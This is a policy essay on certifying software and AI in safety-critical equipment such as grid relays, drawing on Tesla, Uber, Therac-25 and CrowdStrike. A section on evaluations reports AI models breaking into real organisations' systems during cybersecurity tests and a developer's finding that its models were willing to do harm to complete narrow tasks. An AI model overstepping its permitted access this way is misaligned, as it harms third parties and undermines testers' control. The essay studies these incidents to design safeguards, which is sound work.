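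Tesla has a reasonable case, since an attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes. But drivers find it harder to stay attentive as the software improves, and the name "Full Self-Driving" adds to the problem. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that this name and "Autopilot" were misleading, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California’s regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla also sued to reverse the decision. The DMV's action brought the advertising closer to the cars' legal category but left the cars outside the permit system.

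A regulator can spot relabelling by comparing what a company tells its customers with what it tells officials. Revoking registrations worked against Uber because the state had a separate power over the cars. A more lasting remedy is to write rules that apply whatever the label. In 2021, for example, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above.

A relay manufacturer could use Tesla's argument and call its neural network "decision support" because an engineer has half a second to veto each trip. The AI Act leaves room for similar arguments by letting providers judge for themselves whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. A rule covering anything that can open a transmission breaker would apply to the neural network with or without the veto.

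### Moving out of reach

When California acted against Uber's self-driving cars, Uber said it was looking for somewhere else to use them. It was already testing in Pittsburgh, where it did not have to publish any information about crashes. It sent the San Francisco cars to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. California's rules might not have prevented the death, because the car had a safety driver, but California's regulators had no authority over testing in Arizona.

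Uber still wanted to work in California and obtained the state's permit in March 2017. Making access to customers conditional on compliance is the remedy with the best record against companies that move away. The AI Act uses it by covering foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output. It would also work for relays, since a foreign manufacturer's relay has to be installed in a domestic substation to protect a domestic transformer. It works poorly against a company with no assets or customers in the country that wants to regulate it.

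Chips also cross borders. The sponsor of the whistleblower bill cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Location checks might reveal some of this trade, but no country has yet shown that they work on a large scale.

Openly released models are the hardest to control, because anyone can download the parameters and run them in any country, and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, so if a certifier refused a closed model because of its hacking ability, many people could probably download something comparable within the year.

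No remedy has worked reliably once a model's parameters are public. But open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so tests of today's closed models give defenders some warning of roughly what anyone will soon be able to run. Grid operators could use that time to change default passwords and turn on signature checks. A relay with a working check would not run an open model, or any software it wrote, unless the certifier had approved it. The mandate could not stop someone from running the model on a server abroad and using it to search for a flaw in the check.

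## Preventing mistakes in testing, approval and updates

A mandate can fail even when nobody cheats. Designers overlook faults, test tools have bugs, and a certifier's approval of a faulty relay program applies to every copy of it.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that caused deaths and serious injuries.

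The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from earlier machines. One of these, the Therac-20, also had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when the settings are wrong. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A fault in the reused code had only blown fuses on the Therac-20, because the interlocks stopped the beam. The older machine's good record was therefore evidence only that the software and interlocks were safe together. Although the Therac-25's safety depended almost entirely on software, AECL's first safety analysis of the machine left the software out, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

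At a hospital in Texas, the fault appeared when an operator corrected a mistyped setting within about eight seconds and the software missed the correction. A tester who typed slowly would never have triggered it. A different fault caused the last overdose. An eight-bit counter, like the one in the relay proof, returned to zero after 255, and the software skipped a safety check whenever the counter reached zero.

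AECL also dismissed early reports. After the first overdose, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could have malfunctioned, and the company replied that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a third patient was hurt, in Washington State, AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Two more patients received overdoses in Texas before the hospital's staff worked out how to reproduce the fault.

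Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit or mishandle a condition, as the 737 MAX crashes later did. Careful programming is therefore necessary but will prevent only some accidents. When a manufacturer reuses certified software in a new relay, the certifier should find out which parts of the old design guarded against software faults and test the software without them.

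### A faulty test tool at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a program called a sensor that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a configuration file that made them crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

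The file required the sensor to compare 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's checking tool, the Content Validator, passed the file because it was also designed for 21. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests missed the mismatch because the developers had chosen 12 automated test cases that all accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it.

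According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file because it trusted the validator, the general type of file had passed a stress test in March, and earlier files of that type had worked. These were reasonable grounds for optimism, but nobody had run the new file in a real sensor. A certifier could make the same mistake if its fault simulator were based on the same wrong assumption that the relay's designers had made. The certifier should therefore regularly run relay programs with known faults through the simulator and check that they fail.

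CrowdStrike's sensor was certified. The company puts each Windows release of the sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, using the configuration files current at the time. It released the faulty file later and classed it as data, not code. A relay's trip thresholds could fall outside a mandate in the same way, so the certificate should cover every file that can change what the relay does.

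CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It began testing every new file in the part of the sensor that interprets it, hired two outside companies to review its code, and gave customers more control over when they install updates. It also started releasing files in stages, which is especially valuable because it limits the damage from errors nobody has thought of. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

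### Evaluations that reached real companies

Testing can also cause the harm that a mandate is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

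A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections carefully beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

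Other developers then reported similar cases:

- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It blamed a configuration error by Irregular.
- OpenAI reported that a model in one of Irregular's tests had exploited a real website, also because of a configuration error.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* notes that the Wall Street Journal had reported it first.

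Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The scenarios may have shared one faulty setting, but an outside investigator would need Irregular's records to confirm that.

Anthropic's original search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found while collecting records for METR's planned independent investigation. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now thinks the models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious these faults were.

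A mandate would require many more tests of this kind. In the July review, six of the 141,006 runs reached real organisations. At that rate, a million runs a year would produce about 43 such cases. The true number could be far higher or lower, because one wrong setting can affect every run of a test, and one contractor's error affected four developers. Using several contractors would limit how far one error could spread, but few organisations can do this work.

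The law should therefore regulate how people run tests as well as which tests they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, then asked everyone who tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, the environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model what it may and may not touch, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor each run so that they can stop it.

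These are good rules, and a mandate should impose them on developers, contractors and government testers. Isolation can't be the only safeguard, because some tests need an internet connection. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model access.

Monitoring also depends on people taking warnings seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. This is the opposite of an engineer relying too much on a chatbot, and stricter alarms can make reviewers more likely to dismiss warnings. A certifier should record each dismissed warning and the reason for dismissing it, and have a second person check a sample.

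### Why a certificate covers one version

Certification tests provide evidence about the exact version of a program that was tested. If a manufacturer retrains a relay's neural network on new fault records, training can change parameters throughout the network. The new version might detect weak faults near solar farms but miss a fault that the old version caught, and the old test results would not reveal this.

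The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), which mainly concerns air traffic management, includes a draft certification framework that follows this logic. Under its example guidance, developers keep controlled records of the trained parameters and of the data used for training and testing. A retrained certified model needs approval in a follow-on project, although the developer can reuse earlier documents that still apply. The framework's first version covers only uses with low safety stakes, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work for a relay.

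The simplest way to keep a certificate valid is to freeze the software. The FAA notes that repeatable tests may be possible only for locked AI. Freezing suits a relay fairly well, because the current that damages a transformer doesn't change from month to month. But the grid around the relay changes, and frozen software keeps its known security flaws. Recertifying every change avoids both problems if the certifier is fast enough.

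### A monthly model under a six-month review

Suppose a developer finishes a new version of the control-room chatbot on the first of every month, and a certifier takes six months to review a version. The developer submits January's version and gets its certificate in July. By then the developer has finished six newer versions. It submits July's version, and grid operators use January's until July's is certified the following January. The certifier has reviewed two of the year's 12 versions.

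Suppose the developer discovers, just after submitting July's version, that the chatbot recommends opening the wrong breaker during a rare fault. If the correction gets no priority, the certifier will start reviewing it in January and approve it the following July, a year after the discovery.

The certifier could instead review every version as it arrives. It would then run six reviews at once and need about six times as many staff, but operators would still be using a version at least six months old.

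| Rule | Reviews under way at once | Age of the version in use | Wait for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first version | None after approval | Six months at approval, then rising | Indefinite |
| Recertify, one review at a time | One | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Recertify every version | Six | 6 to 7 months | 6 months |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | None for changes within the range | About a month or less | As long as the agreed tests take |

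If reviews were slow, developers would save up changes and submit them together. This would reduce the number of reviews but make a new fault harder to trace, because any of dozens of changes could have caused it.

An emergency procedure would help with urgent corrections, but it could also let faulty ones through. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a configuration file, which went out by a fast route for urgent updates, separate from the slower process for new sensor releases. An urgent correction to the chatbot should move to the front of the queue but still go through every automated test that can be run in a few days. The certifier could finish the review after release, under a certificate that expires if the results are bad.

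### Approving changes in advance

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and it can avoid repeated reviews of those that use AI. Since December 2022, American law has expressly allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, it might retrain scan-reading software to work with a new model of scanner, provided the software passes a test the agency has already accepted. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale.

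A relay manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain its network every month on new fault records, keeping the same inputs, outputs and number of units. Suppose each version has to trip correctly on 3,000 new simulated faults. Each update gives an unreliable version another chance to pass by luck. If the manufacturer produced 12 versions in a year, and each failed on an average of one fault in 1,000, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one passed. To keep that chance at about 5%, the plan would have to require about 5,500 faults per version. At one fault a second, testing each version would take only about an hour and a half.

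False trips are a bigger obstacle, because testing for them to SIL 3 on live lines takes about four months even with 10,000 relays. The manufacturer could finish that test between monthly updates only if it had enough recorded readings to replay at high speed. Without those recordings, the plan should allow about three updates a year.

The plan should also require comparing each version with a fixed pass mark, not with the version before it. If a rule let each monthly version fail up to 5% more often than the last, the failure rate could more than triple in two years without any update breaking the rule.

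Advance approval works much less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything that another month of training might change. One saved version of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower attack, but a later one completed it. A plan approved in advance could reasonably cover a narrow change, such as blocking another kind of dangerous request. After further training, the model's capabilities should be tested again before release.

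### Finding errors after approval

Incident reporting might have ended the Therac-25 accidents sooner, since hospitals that asked AECL about an injury did not learn of earlier cases elsewhere. Leveson's *Medical Devices* adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software. A mandate should therefore require manufacturers and operators to report failures to the regulator, and give an independent body the power to investigate.

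The duty to report failures should cover those that happen during testing and those that do no apparent harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped before doing further damage. Yet Irregular had told the affected developers about the problem in late July, about seven weeks before Google's public confirmation. Other testers could have used that time to look for the same error.

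Reports also need a standard form. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, contrasts Irregular's post with AISI's report on its own tests, which named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents, and stated when the institute detected them. Public logs can't make up for poor disclosures. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident log, dates Anthropic's incidents from April to July, omitting the one from January.

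Companies may object that detailed reports would help attackers or invite lawsuits. The regulator could receive the details immediately and publish them once the company has fixed the flaw. It should also punish concealment much more heavily than an honest mistake, or engineers will have a reason to keep quiet.

Having a second laboratory repeat a test independently catches errors that the first can't see, but not if both use the same faulty simulator. The second laboratory should therefore build its own simulator from the specification. For AI models, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement from October 2026 in which six METR staff work with Anthropic's internal systems and can publish findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This is much better than relying on documents the developer selects, but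 Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and a mandate could make it compulsory.

Releasing an update in stages tests it in real use. Suppose a manufacturer installs a new version in 100 relays, which together meet about 25 real faults in three months. If the version misses one fault in ten, there is a 93% chance of at least one miss in that time. If it misses one in 100, the chance is only 22%. A staged release is therefore a good defence against gross errors such as CrowdStrike's, but it can't replace testing against thousands of simulated faults.

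When these methods reveal a dangerous fault, the regulator needs the authority to withdraw the certificate without the manufacturer's agreement. In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, American and Canadian regulators instructed AECL to tell customers to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. That was 20 months after the first overdose, and for much of that time the company had insisted that its machine was safe.

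Withdrawal is harder for relays, because switching off thousands at once would leave transformers unprotected. So the regulator would usually order operators to return to the last certified version that lacks the fault. Each relay should keep a copy of that version and be able to start it even if the new one crashes. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, it protected only the computers that had not yet received it, and technicians had to repair many of the others by hand.
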